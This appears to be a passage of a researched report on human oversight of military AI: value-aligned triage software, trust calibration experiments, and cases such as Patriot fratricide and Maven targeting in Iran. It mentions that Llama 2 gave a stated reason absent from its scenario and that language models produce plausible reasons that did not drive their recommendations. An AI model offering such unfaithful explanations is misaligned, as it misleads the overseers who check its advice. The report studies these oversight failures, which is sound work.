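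Britain has since run its own version. The October 2025 trials took place in Colchester and at Brize Norton, and 16 Medical Regiment took part, according to ParaData, a website about British airborne forces. Dstl measured participants' attributes at a desk and then in virtual reality, before showing them an AI "lead medic" that either matched them or didn't. The attributes included merit and affiliation focus, and the quality and quantity of life that patients could expect. Dstl published its account in March 2026 but gave no results.

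### From triage to cyber defence

In March 2022, DARPA announced In the Moment, a three-and-a-half-year programme. The first 24 months would cover triage in small units, and the next 18 would cover mass-casualty events, where decisions are more complex. DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) announced the teams in June 2023 and still listed mass-casualty triage as the second phase. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology would measure human attributes, while Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research would build the algorithms.

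The second phase, which began in April 2025, moved to cyber defence instead. Network defenders have to balance confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (keeping it accurate) and availability (keeping systems running). Disconnecting an infected server may protect secrets but cut off a unit that depends on it, so experts can disagree about this as they do about triage. Mass casualties remained part of the research, since McVay and colleagues' search-or-stay attribute refers to them and the British trials simulated them.

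Kitware has described the new phase's main target in two ways. One account says that people should prefer aligned systems to baseline systems 85% of the time, up from 60%. The other, Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), says that people should delegate 85% of decisions to AI, up from 60% in the first phase. A system could meet the first target without anyone delegating more often, if people liked the baseline less. McVay and colleagues also report a figure of 85%, for forced choices. It resembles the first target, but it comes from triage and only from people who were willing to delegate. Kitware's January 2026 account gives no results for cyber defence.

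The change of subject also makes the programme's aim more immediate, because computer attacks can move faster than people can respond, which gives a defender more reason than a medic to let software act alone. Turek said in 2023 that he expected the research to support both fully automated decisions and ones that a human could override. By October 2024, when Patrick Shafto was programme manager, DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024) described the goal as algorithms that people trust to make decisions independently.

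### Giving medical staff three different roles

People who choose to delegate may feel differently once the system is making the decisions. TNO explored this with three ways of dividing the work between people and the system. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), seven Dutch health professionals triaged patients in a simulated hospital during a pandemic. They weren't military medics, though four had done triage as volunteers for organisations such as the Red Cross.

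Each patient could go to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home, and there weren't enough beds for everyone. Patients who waited too long got worse. The participants first triaged 16 patients alone, then worked through a new set of 16 in each role while describing their thoughts aloud:

- As **advised decision-makers**, they saw the system's recommendation and made every decision themselves.
- When **sharing out patients**, they received the moral dilemmas, such as two patients who needed the last bed, while the system handled the rest. They could take back any patient.
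- As **supervisors**, they watched the system make every decision and couldn't intervene. They could only change its values before a later session.

Participants were in the loop when the system advised them. When they shared patients with the system, they were on the loop for the patients it kept. The supervisors, despite their name, were out of the loop because they could watch decisions but not stop them.

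Participants felt most in control when they only received advice, and five of the seven ranked that role first. They also felt more responsible for the patients in that role, rating their responsibility about 4.6 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.2 when they shared the work. Six ranked supervising last, and the seventh liked it only if a person could overrule the system.

The system in the supervised role followed each participant's own values, which van der Waa and colleagues had collected with a questionnaire. Some participants noticed this and said it helped them trust the system. But none of them felt that setting its values beforehand gave them control over what it did, and they felt less responsible for its decisions. This matters for In the Moment because a medic may willingly choose an aligned system over an unaligned one and still feel the decisions are no longer hers, which could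 make her less inclined to look for its mistakes.

When sharing the work with the system, five of the seven participants struggled to keep track of all the patients, because each bed the system filled changed what they could do for their own patients. The other two relied on the system and had more time to think. One participant deliberately left patients with the system so that they would get care sooner. The main reason was time pressure, though it would look like trust to an observer.

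The system could explain its decisions, a feature that another triage study tested on 263 civilians. The Dutch participants liked the idea but hardly used the explanations. One supervisor said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". Two participants thought patients arrived faster than they would in reality, but the group rated the stress as fairly realistic, at 76 out of 100.

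The feeling of control also wasn't a good guide to who was influencing the decisions. When the advice differed from their own view, many participants took that as a sign to change their minds, and they felt fully in control as they did so. They assumed the advice represented the opinions of other doctors, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best". They may have had good reason to believe this, because the experimental design called for advice learned from doctors. But van der Waa and colleagues had based the advice on the choices of ten non-experts, who knew less than the participants and hadn't had to worry about running out of beds.

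Seven people are too few to estimate how common these reactions are. Everyone also tried the roles in the same order, so supervising may have seemed worse partly because it came last, after an hour or more of stressful work. Nobody compared the roles by how many simulated patients survived. The experiment is most useful for identifying problems to look for in a larger trial with military medics.

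### Copying bias and favouritism

Software that matches a medic's values will also match her prejudices. Affiliation focus, for example, is defined as a preference for one's own unit. Hu and colleagues define a lack of fairness as favouring friends, members of one's own group or people of high status, and tested whether language models could imitate both low and high fairness. *ALIGN* (2025) describes software for comparing such systems, in which a user can change the values a system follows by choosing a setting that loads new instructions. An officer could therefore change whom the system favours without retraining it.

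The harm from this preference depends on when it applies. If it only breaks ties between equally urgent patients, it causes no extra deaths, though the patient who waits may still have reason to feel wronged. Dstl describes affiliation focus as a choice between people with comparable injuries. McVay and colleagues' definition has no such limit, so it could include treating a comrade's broken arm before a stranger's bleeding leg. That would conflict with the First Geneva Convention, which allows only urgent medical reasons to determine who is treated first.

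Under TNO's scoring rule, small preferences could together outweigh the severity of a patient's symptoms. The system gave each patient 3, 2 or 1 points for severe, average or mild symptoms. It then added or subtracted a quarter of a point for each of up to four personal characteristics that the participant had said should matter, and sent anyone with at least 2.5 points to intensive care. If a participant favoured people under 60, medical workers, women and parents, a 40-year-old mother who worked as a nurse and had average symptoms would score 3 and go to intensive care. A childless man of 65 with severe symptoms and no medical job would score 2 and go to an ordinary ward, even if the participant had meant each preference only as a tie-breaker.

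The programme's best reply is that leaving a person's values out doesn't make software neutral. Hu and colleagues found that without instructions, Falcon 7B chose the "high" answer 61% of the time, a tendency nobody had picked. DARPA also argues that fixed values would suit military work badly because commanders' priorities change with the situation. An explicit setting at least lets other people see and dispute a preference, which is harder when a medic favours her friends without realising it.

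Kitware adds that its system reduces unintended bias because the language model only rates the options and gives reasons, while a formula makes the choice. It gives no figures for this. The ratings could themselves be biased, for example if a stereotype led the model to rate one patient as more to blame for his injuries. The written reasons aren't always reliable either. When Hu and colleagues set Llama 2 to be risk-averse in the field-hospital scenario, its stated reason for splitting up the patients was that treating all six together would lower the overall survival rate, which wasn't stated in the scenario. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't fully explore ways to reduce bias.

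DARPA also has ethical and legal advisers working with the teams throughout the research. They could recommend limits on which values a system may copy. For instance, a medical service could fix affiliation focus at zero for everyone. But the system would be a poorer match for medics who favour their own unit, and if McVay and colleagues are right about alignment, those medics would trust the fairer system less.

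## Helping operators trust a system as much as it deserves

A medic who trusts triage software because it reflects her values may still follow it when it assesses a wound incorrectly. She needs a way to tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. Designers have tried showing operators the system's reasons, its confidence and more of its plan, and trainers can let operators practise with it. Any of these can make operators trust the system more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

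### Explanations

An explanation gives the operator something to check that a ranking alone does not. If the software's explanation for ranking a casualty last is that he is breathing normally, and the medic can see that he isn't, she has a reason to overrule the ranking.

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study that tested explanations on 263 civilians with no triage training. Researchers at Soar Technology (SoarTech) and the University of Massachusetts Lowell ran it as part of In the Moment. Participants made choices in written triage scenarios, then saw simulated decision-makers make either the same or the opposite choices in similar scenarios. One group saw an explanation with every decision, another had to press a button to see it, and a third got none. Participants then rated their trust on a five-point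 scale.

Agreement had a clearer effect on trust than explanations did. When the decision-maker made the same choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high (p = .02). With no explanation, the odds were 0.64 times what they were with an explanation behind a button, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10). Displaying the explanation instead of putting it behind the button made almost no difference.

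Smith and colleagues' regression doesn't support their conclusion that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the decision. The effect of explanations didn't differ significantly between agreement and disagreement, and the estimate was larger for disagreement. Compared with no explanation, displaying one multiplied the odds of higher trust by about 1.5 when participants disagreed and 1.1 when they agreed. If that difference is real, explanations raise trust most among people who would have chosen differently, which is dangerous when those people are right.

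The study has no results for accuracy or workload. Accuracy would have been hard to define, because the dilemmas had no agreed right answer. Participants also rated decisions that someone else had already made, rather than accepting or rejecting advice. The pilot therefore can't show whether explanations help a medic catch mistakes, or whether reading them takes time that a patient needs. Smith and colleagues recommend repeating the work under time pressure, and following people's trust over a longer period that includes some AI errors.

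Villavicencio and colleagues cite civilian studies in which explanations had no effect or increased overreliance. In another, people who saw each step of a language model's work became more critical of it, but the extra information overloaded them and the team did no better.

### Displayed confidence

A system's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the system is right. Suppose triage software makes ten recommendations, each with 80% confidence. If eight are right, the confidence matches the results, but if only six are, the software seems overconfident. Ten cases are too few to be sure, because software that is right only 60% of the time would still get at least eight of ten right about one time in six.

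If the software reports 80% confidence in each of ten recommendations and eight are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but the medic can't tell which two to check. Suppose instead that it reports 100% confidence in five and 60% in the other five, and that it gets all of the first five and three of the others right. It is still calibrated and still right eight times out of ten, but now she can accept the first five immediately and spend her time on the rest, which include both mistakes.

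The way a system displays its uncertainty can change whether people check its answers. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment with medical questions, people who saw no uncertainty information opened links on about 56% of questions and searched the web on 34%. A diagram that scored each step of the model's reasoning cut these figures to 32% and 25%. Neither a single score for the whole answer nor highlighting of uncertain words had a significant effect on checking.

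Less checking isn't necessarily worse. People with the diagram searched after 34% of the model's wrong answers but only 16% of its right ones, while people with no display searched at rates that didn't differ significantly between the two. Those with the diagram may have used the scores to decide when a search was worthwhile. But they were 65% accurate, compared with 66% for people with no display, so at best the diagram saved them some effort.

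The single score and the diagram also made participants less sure of their final answers. People who lose confidence in their own judgement may defer more to the machine, which is the opposite of what an uncertainty display is meant to achieve.

The quality of the scores may explain part of the disappointing result. Language models are often overconfident when they are wrong, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept this overconfidence to make the test realistic. Displaying a misleading score more clearly only makes it more likely to mislead people. Wording matters too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others in which people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well. None of this work tested medics, who might make better use of the same information.

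### Showing the plan, the reasons and the uncertainty

The US Army Research Laboratory has studied **transparency**, meaning how much an interface shows of what a system is doing and why. Its researchers divide the information into levels. The most basic display shows the system's plan, the next adds its reasoning, and a fuller one adds the likely outcome and what the system is unsure about. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science organisation, compares five experiments that added information in steps.

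The clearest results come from Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. Participants directed uncrewed vehicles while a software agent recommended one plan and offered another as a backup. In three of the eight missions, outside information, such as new intelligence or the commander's intent, made the agent's first choice wrong. Participants received some of this information in messages, so they could catch the mistake.

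In the basic condition, participants saw only the plans. In the next, they also saw how factors such as speed and coverage had shaped the recommendation. The fullest display added the agent's specific uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

The first two columns of results below come from Bhaskara's figures. The others follow from them if we assume that the backup plan was right whenever the first choice was wrong. The break-even error rates do not account for delay.

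| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions overall | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% | 30% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% | 16% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% | 12% |

The agent alone would have been right 62.5% of the time. Adding a human check raised accuracy with every display, by about 6 percentage points when the display showed only the plans and about 24 when it showed the most information. Information about uncertainty barely changed how often people accepted right advice, but it made them much better at rejecting wrong advice. Neither workload nor response time increased.

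This is unusually good evidence that an interface can improve a human check, but the result depends on the agent often being wrong. Even with the fullest display, people rejected 11% of its correct recommendations. If they did the same with an agent that was right 97% of the time, their check would reduce the share of correct decisions to about 89%.

More information can also undo the benefit. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 people supervised a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city. Over three half-hour missions, an agent called RoboLeader recommended a new route 18 times and was wrong six times. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason such as dense fog, and a third saw the reason and how many hours old the report was.

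People who saw the reason for a recommendation accepted fewer wrong recommendations than people who saw only the recommendation. That improvement disappeared when people were also shown the age of the report. Bhaskara found no difference between the groups in how often they rejected correct recommendations.

A report's age matters because fog may clear in six hours. But participants had no rule for how much weight to give the age, and Wright and colleagues think this ambiguity encouraged complacency. The vehicle agent's uncertainty about fog was easier to use because it identified a specific assumption that might be wrong. That could explain why extra detail helped in one experiment and hurt in the other, although the tasks differed in many other ways.

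In a second convoy experiment, participants could see hazards on the proposed route as well as the current one. RoboLeader's reasons then had little effect on complacency, perhaps because people could work out more for themselves. Seeing the report's age still seemed to make them decide faster and do worse. In another Army experiment in Bhaskara's review, participants planned routes for a squad of soldiers and a robot. Showing them the reasoning reduced fuel use, but adding predicted consequences to the reasoning increased it.

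Designers can involve operators earlier, instead of showing them more about a finished recommendation. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), funded by Sandia National Laboratories, tested this with an AI that recommended trajectories. Involving people when the system gathers information increased their workload, but it also made them less prone to overreliance and improved results when the AI was unreliable. Letting them interact more with the suggested solution worked less well, and they trusted the AI less when it was 100% reliable.

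The Army results may not carry over to newer systems. The researchers had prepared RoboLeader's reasons in advance. A language model can produce a plausible reason that did not affect its recommendation, and an operator who checks that reason will learn little about whether the recommendation is right.

### Practising with failures

An operator who has only seen software succeed can't tell whether it is always right or fails only in situations she hasn't met. The triage software in the earlier example is right 95% of the time about bleeding limbs and 60% of the time about chest injuries. A medic who practises on 20 limb cases will see one mistake on average and learn nothing about the software's accuracy on chest injuries. If she practised on five chest cases, she would see two mistakes on average. If an instructor then explains that the camera can't detect internal bleeding, she can predict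 other cases in which the software will be less reliable.

A medic who sees a system fail without understanding why may learn only to trust it less. *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*, from the U.S. Army, describes an experiment in which people who had seen a robot make an error kept rating it as less reliable even when it made no more. Their ratings slowly recovered, but they stayed less confident in their own assessments than people who had never seen an error. Some loss of trust is reasonable, since an error is evidence of unreliability. It becomes a problem if the medic starts rejecting the software's good advice about limbs after seeing it misread a chest.

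Training can also mislead people about how often a system fails. Instructors need to plant many errors so that people can practice catching them, and a medic who has seen three bad recommendations in every eight may expect the same rate in the field. Telling her the real rate would help, though she may still remember the exercise better than the statistic. Smith and colleagues mention another approach, in which participants worked with an AI's training data and learned how the model operated. The participants understood the model better but also trusted it more, which is useful only if they place the extra trust in the right recommendations.

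Evidence that training itself makes the difference is hard to find. The West Point cadets' attention to how well an adviser had been tested, for example, could come from selection as much as from training. In their second experiment, Wright and colleagues measured traits including spatial ability, working memory and attitudes to automation, and found that differences between individuals were associated with differences in complacency, performance and trust. An academy that selects for any of these traits could produce careful operators without teaching them anything about AI.

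Improvement from practice can also look like an effect of the technology. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports a French-American pilot study in which participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter without assistance, then with a simple autopilot, then with an AI that recommended when it should take control. They then repeated the sequence. Average performance rose from 64% to 81% to 89% across the three modes, and the workload score fell from 14.4 to 12.6 out of 20. But the mission scenario stayed the same, and the AI flights came third and sixth while the unassisted ones came first and fourth, so some of the gain probably came from practice. Paul and colleagues also don't separate good takeover advice from bad, so we can't tell from their results whether participants accepted the right recommendations.

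To isolate the effect of training, researchers could randomly assign medics from the same intake to two courses of equal length. One group would practise only with good recommendations, while the other would also see failures and learn the reasons for them. Both groups would then face new cases, some with wrong advice. Detecting a fall in the acceptance of wrong advice from 33% to 20% would take about 180 wrong recommendations per group by the usual statistical standards. If each medic saw six, each group would need somewhat more than 30 medics, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. An army that already trains hundreds of medics could run such a trial fairly cheaply.

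### When one drone in a group fails

An operator who supervises several machines has to decide whether one machine's failure is a reason to trust the others less. Earlier laboratory studies found a "pull-down effect", in which one unreliable component lowers people's trust in all the components. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) reports that Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues tested whether this happens to experienced fighter pilots.

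Thirteen active and retired pilots flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each, they watched four drones for errors, reported unusual behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. Four of the scenarios included an unreliable drone, which increased the pilots' workload but didn't significantly reduce their trust in the reliable drones. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities made no clear difference.

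Lyons warned against relying on a single small study. With 13 people, a simple paired comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a drop in trust only if the drop is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which is large. The study could have missed a moderate pull-down effect in the pilots. The contrast with earlier studies can't show that flying experience protects people from this effect, because the pilots differed from laboratory participants in selection and training, and did a different task.

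When one of a pilot's four drones fails, she isn't always right to trust the other three as much as before. If the drone has a damaged sensor, she has little reason to doubt the rest. But if it misidentified a target because of a software fault, and all four run the same software, she should trust all of them less in similar conditions. She needs to know what failed as well as which drone, so a display that reported the likely cause might help her more than one that only marked the drone as unreliable.

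### Telling better judgement from higher trust

A remedy improves calibration if it leads people to accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. The gap between the two acceptance rates is a convenient measure of this. It is zero for someone who accepts everything, rejects everything or chooses at random, and 100 percentage points for someone who accepts all the right advice and none of the wrong advice.

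The participants in Mercado and colleagues' study passed this test. When the screen showed only the plans, they accepted 76% of correct advice and 45% of wrong advice, a gap of 31 percentage points. With the most detailed display, the gap was 70 points.

By the same test, the highlighted words in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment didn't help. Agreement with right answers rose from about 83% to 89%, but agreement with wrong ones also rose, from about 52% to 57%, so the gap stayed at 31 points. With a single score for the whole answer, people agreed with fewer right answers (77%) and more wrong ones (55%). However, the displays didn't differ to a statistically significant degree in how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

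A trust questionnaire can't replace this test. Mercado and colleagues found that when they added information about uncertainty, trust rose and people also rejected more bad advice. But Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant differences in participants' ratings of the model after the experiment, even though the displays had changed how often they agreed with it or checked it. So when operators come to trust a tool more, as some did in DASH 3, that alone doesn't show better judgement. If trust rises but the gap doesn't, automation bias will probably increase.

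Overall accuracy can mislead in the same way. In the medical experiment, highlighting words made people agree with the model more often, but this brought no benefit because half of the model's answers were wrong. If people agreed at the same rates with a model that was right 95% of the time, highlighting would raise their accuracy from about 81% to 86%. A designer might conclude that highlighting helped people check the model, when it only made them agree more often and they were still less accurate than the model alone.

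## What systems in service have shown

Researchers plant errors in their experiments, but in a war nobody does, and people usually discover an error only after somebody has died. Inquiries also tend to follow disasters rather than checks that worked, so we can't learn from cases in real operations how often a human check succeeds. These cases can still show whether people in the field make the same mistakes as students and cadets in the laboratory, and why one military system works better when it doesn't wait for a human.

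### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar, receives their transponder codes and guides missiles to targets. The crew were in the loop, as they decided what each aircraft was and Captain Will Rogers authorised the launch.

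The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. Its flight lasted about seven minutes. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. During that time, crew members told him the aircraft was an F-14 fighter and was descending towards the ship. But the data Aegis recorded showed it climbing steadily along a civilian air route and sending a civilian code.

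Fogarty's findings don't quite support the claim by Kahn and colleagues that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected this. That would make the case an example of algorithm aversion. Aegis displayed the altitude and the transponder code but didn't identify the aircraft as an airliner, so the crew had no correct recommendation to reject. They had also picked up a military code, which Fogarty thought probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The crew misread and misreported good data, and then trusted their own reports.

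Fogarty attributed this to stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data, which he called "scenario fulfillment". Once the crew expected an attack, they fitted new information to that expectation. One officer said the aircraft might be commercial, but this didn't change the decision. The display also made the mistake easier to make. It showed altitude as a number on a small screen, so an operator had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

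The crew resemble the cadets who kept a wrong first answer after seeing correct advice, except that nobody told the crew plainly that their answer was wrong. The machine's data were right, but that doesn't show it should have decided alone. It would have needed a rule for turning altitude and codes into a decision to fire, and the investigation didn't test one. A rule that treated any unidentified aircraft approaching from Bandar Abbas as hostile would have killed the same 290 people, though a cautious rule would have spared the airliner.

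### Patriot batteries, 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two, after the system classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. Between these incidents, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it, but nobody was hurt.

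In the Tornado case, the battery's crew were in the loop and had about a minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry. The Tornado gave no friendly reply when the battery interrogated its transponder. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew had little information from other units to check the classification against. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it had covered generic threats rather than false alarms. They accepted the classification and fired.

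The crew had some reason to hurry, because a longer check could have killed them if the radar contact really had been an anti-radiation missile. Like the participants in Holbrook and colleagues' drone simulation, they also had little other information to compare with the machine's output.

The second shootdown shows how easily people can be wrong about who is in control. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes it in his book *Army of None* (2018). The operators had kept their launchers on standby as a safeguard, but the system was in automatic mode. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready" to prepare for a possible engagement, thinking that firing would take a separate decision, but the system fired without one.

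In its 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles a success, with nine engaged during the campaign. It also found that the system identified friendly aircraft poorly, that batteries had too little information about the wider air battle, and that crews had learned to trust the software of a largely automatic system. That arrangement suits a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that the some 60 Patriot units deployed had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to occur.

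The board's reasoning explains why crews needed to doubt a system that was almost always right. Suppose Patriot units observed friendly aircraft a million times and misclassified only one observation in 200,000. That would produce five false alarms alongside nine alarms for real missiles, so about 36% of the alarms would be false. A crew member who had heard that the system was 99.9995% accurate about friendly aircraft might reasonably fire at once, without realising how often its alarms were false.

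After the war, the Army asked John Hawley and Anna Mares of the Army Research Laboratory to study how Patriot crews trained and worked. They concluded that the Army had automated Patriot's control tasks without thinking enough about what remained for people to do. It had then trained crews with drills that had set responses, which gave them little practice judging whether a classification made sense. Hawley also wrote that the misclassification problem had appeared in earlier tests. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that supervising an automatic system takes more expertise than operating a manual one, because the supervisor must notice a rare failure and understand it in seconds.

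The *Vincennes* crew should have relied more on their system's data, and the Patriot crews should have relied less on their system's classifications. Telling operators to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, would therefore have helped in one case and done harm in the other. Crews on both systems needed to know which outputs were reliable. The Patriot crews in particular needed practice with false alarms, which their training hadn't included.

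### The system that takes control from the pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, stops a fighter jet from hitting the ground. The US Air Force began adding it to F-16s in 2014. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have passed out after a hard turn drained blood from their brain. *Human Performance Wing Team Researches Human-Machine Trust* (2016) describes such crashes as a leading cause of pilot deaths.

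The system repeatedly predicts the path the jet would take in an emergency recovery and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When that path is about to run into the ground, the system rolls the jet upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. It acts without the pilot's approval because an unconscious pilot can't respond, and a disoriented one may be sure that he is climbing when he is diving. The jet would also lose height while he decided. The pilot is on the loop while he is conscious, because he can override the system, but out of the loop if he passes out.

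Fighter pilots often fly low and dive on purpose, so a system that acted too early would get in their way. The designers ranked avoiding harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second and preventing collisions third. In practice, this means the system acts as late as possible. If pilots who are flying low deliberately always pull up with at least two seconds to spare, a system that stepped in at three seconds would interrupt many of them, while one that waited until a second and a half would interrupt hardly any. Waiting leaves only a small margin for error in the map or the prediction.

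*Teaming Up With AI* (Seck, 2023) reports that false alarms and "nuisance pull-ups" in early versions led some pilots to switch the system off. The technology then improved, and new rules required pilots to use it. The system had saved four pilots by September 2016 and 11 by November 2023. The current total may be higher.

A count of saves leaves out any harm the system caused, so it doesn't measure the net gain. Neither account mentions a death or a lost aircraft caused by the system, and an unwanted climb of a few seconds is unlikely to kill anyone in most circumstances. It is also unusually clear what would have happened without the system, because an unconscious pilot whose jet is diving at the ground will almost certainly die unless something else flies it.

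Joseph Lyons studied how pilots' trust in Auto GCAS changed. In the 2016 account, he says pilots disliked the idea of a system taking full control but learned to appreciate that it could save their lives and that it rarely interfered. His team also looked for cases in which it did interfere and passed them to the people improving the system. The account gives no trust scores, so readers can't tell how much pilots' opinions changed or how much each rescue or case of interference influenced them.

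Lyons also says that a driver who has automatic cruise control and uses it obviously trusts it. That inference fails when commanders make use compulsory, because a pilot who dislikes Auto GCAS will then fly with it anyway. Reliance rises immediately, but trust may come later or not at all. By the time pilots accepted the system, the software had improved, the rules had changed and word of the saves had spread, so it is hard to say which of these persuaded them.

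The compulsory rule may have mattered because pilots who switch a system off never find out whether it has improved. Seck describes a pilot in a DARPA air combat experiment who turned off his AI assistant before it could help him because he was convinced it would make mistakes. An order to keep a system on can overcome this aversion, but it's only a good order if the system is reliable enough. The Patriot crews' training also encouraged them to rely on automation, and they relied on it when it was wrong.

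### AI-assisted targeting in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces used AI to help choose targets. Their main tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme launched in 2017. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book about the programme, says in an interview that every US combatant command now uses the system (Hendrix, 2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*).

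Maven combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence from more than 179 data feeds, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated how it identifies possible targets and moves them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. He said people previously had to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems, according to Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (2026). Lyngaas's unnamed sources said that Claude, Anthropic's language model, has also helped sift the data and flag possible targets.

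The savings in staff and time are large. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier work by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They also write that in the war with Iran, Maven gave senior commanders information within minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take.

The Pentagon says people remain in the loop. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee, adding that AI was not making lethal decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, whose US Central Command is running the war, said humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

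Critics mostly accept that a human approves each strike but question how much that person can verify. Manson says that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. At ten minutes per check, 1,000 targets a day would take about 21 reviewers working eight-hour shifts, and 5,000 would take about 104. A command that added the software without adding reviewers would have to shorten the checks or skip some.

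But processing a target doesn't necessarily mean striking it. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) puts the number of targets struck in the first month at 13,000, or about 430 a day, far below the 5,000 Maven could process in a day. How well people checked the targets that were struck depends on how many reviewers there were and how long they spent, and the Pentagon hasn't published either figure.

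Manson also describes an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic, came to like the system and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why it had flagged each target. His check may have been worth as little as that of the medic who taps "accept" every time. But this is one soldier's account, and if nearly all the targets were good, a careful checker would also have accepted nearly all of them. Recording how he responded to planted errors would show whether he was checking carefully.

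In September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on AI targeting. Witnesses said that human approval might not be enough to ensure human control over AI-enabled decisions, and critics warned that targeting could move faster than people can authenticate what they approve (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The warning fits the experiments, in which people who couldn't check advice tended to follow it, but it doesn't measure how often officers in this war approved a bad target.

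Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, but that their users may have been unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, added that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. His criticism would apply even if every target were correctly identified, because a human who checks whether a building is a missile depot isn't checking whether destroying it will help win the war.

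The most disputed strike of the war came on its first day, when two Tomahawk missiles hit the compound of the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), citing Drop Site News, gives a death toll of at least 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media put the total at 175 or more. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that the United States was responsible.

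Sources told the Washington Post that the school was on a US target list and may have been mistaken for a military site, in a story The Philadelphia Inquirer carried as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Later accounts of how this happened rely mostly on a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen anonymous current and former officials. Many outlets have repeated Bloomberg's findings, but their reports shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

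NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises that investigation. The school stood on land that was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. By 2017, it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and an image from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch. Intelligence analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as military, and the entry went into Maven with other potential targets. The school was then among the recommended targets for the first day.

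The New York Times reported that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that didn't show the school, but images of that age should have shown the walls and the pitch. The images may have been older than reported, which would be a fault in the data, or they may have shown the building without anyone recognising it as a school, which would be a fault in the check.

Officials also told Bloomberg that some personnel at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they made an error of omission, taking the lack of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong. The aircraft experiments couldn't detect this kind of mistake. Palantir replied that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The officials and Palantir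 could both be right, since a system can work as its contract specifies while its users believe it does more.

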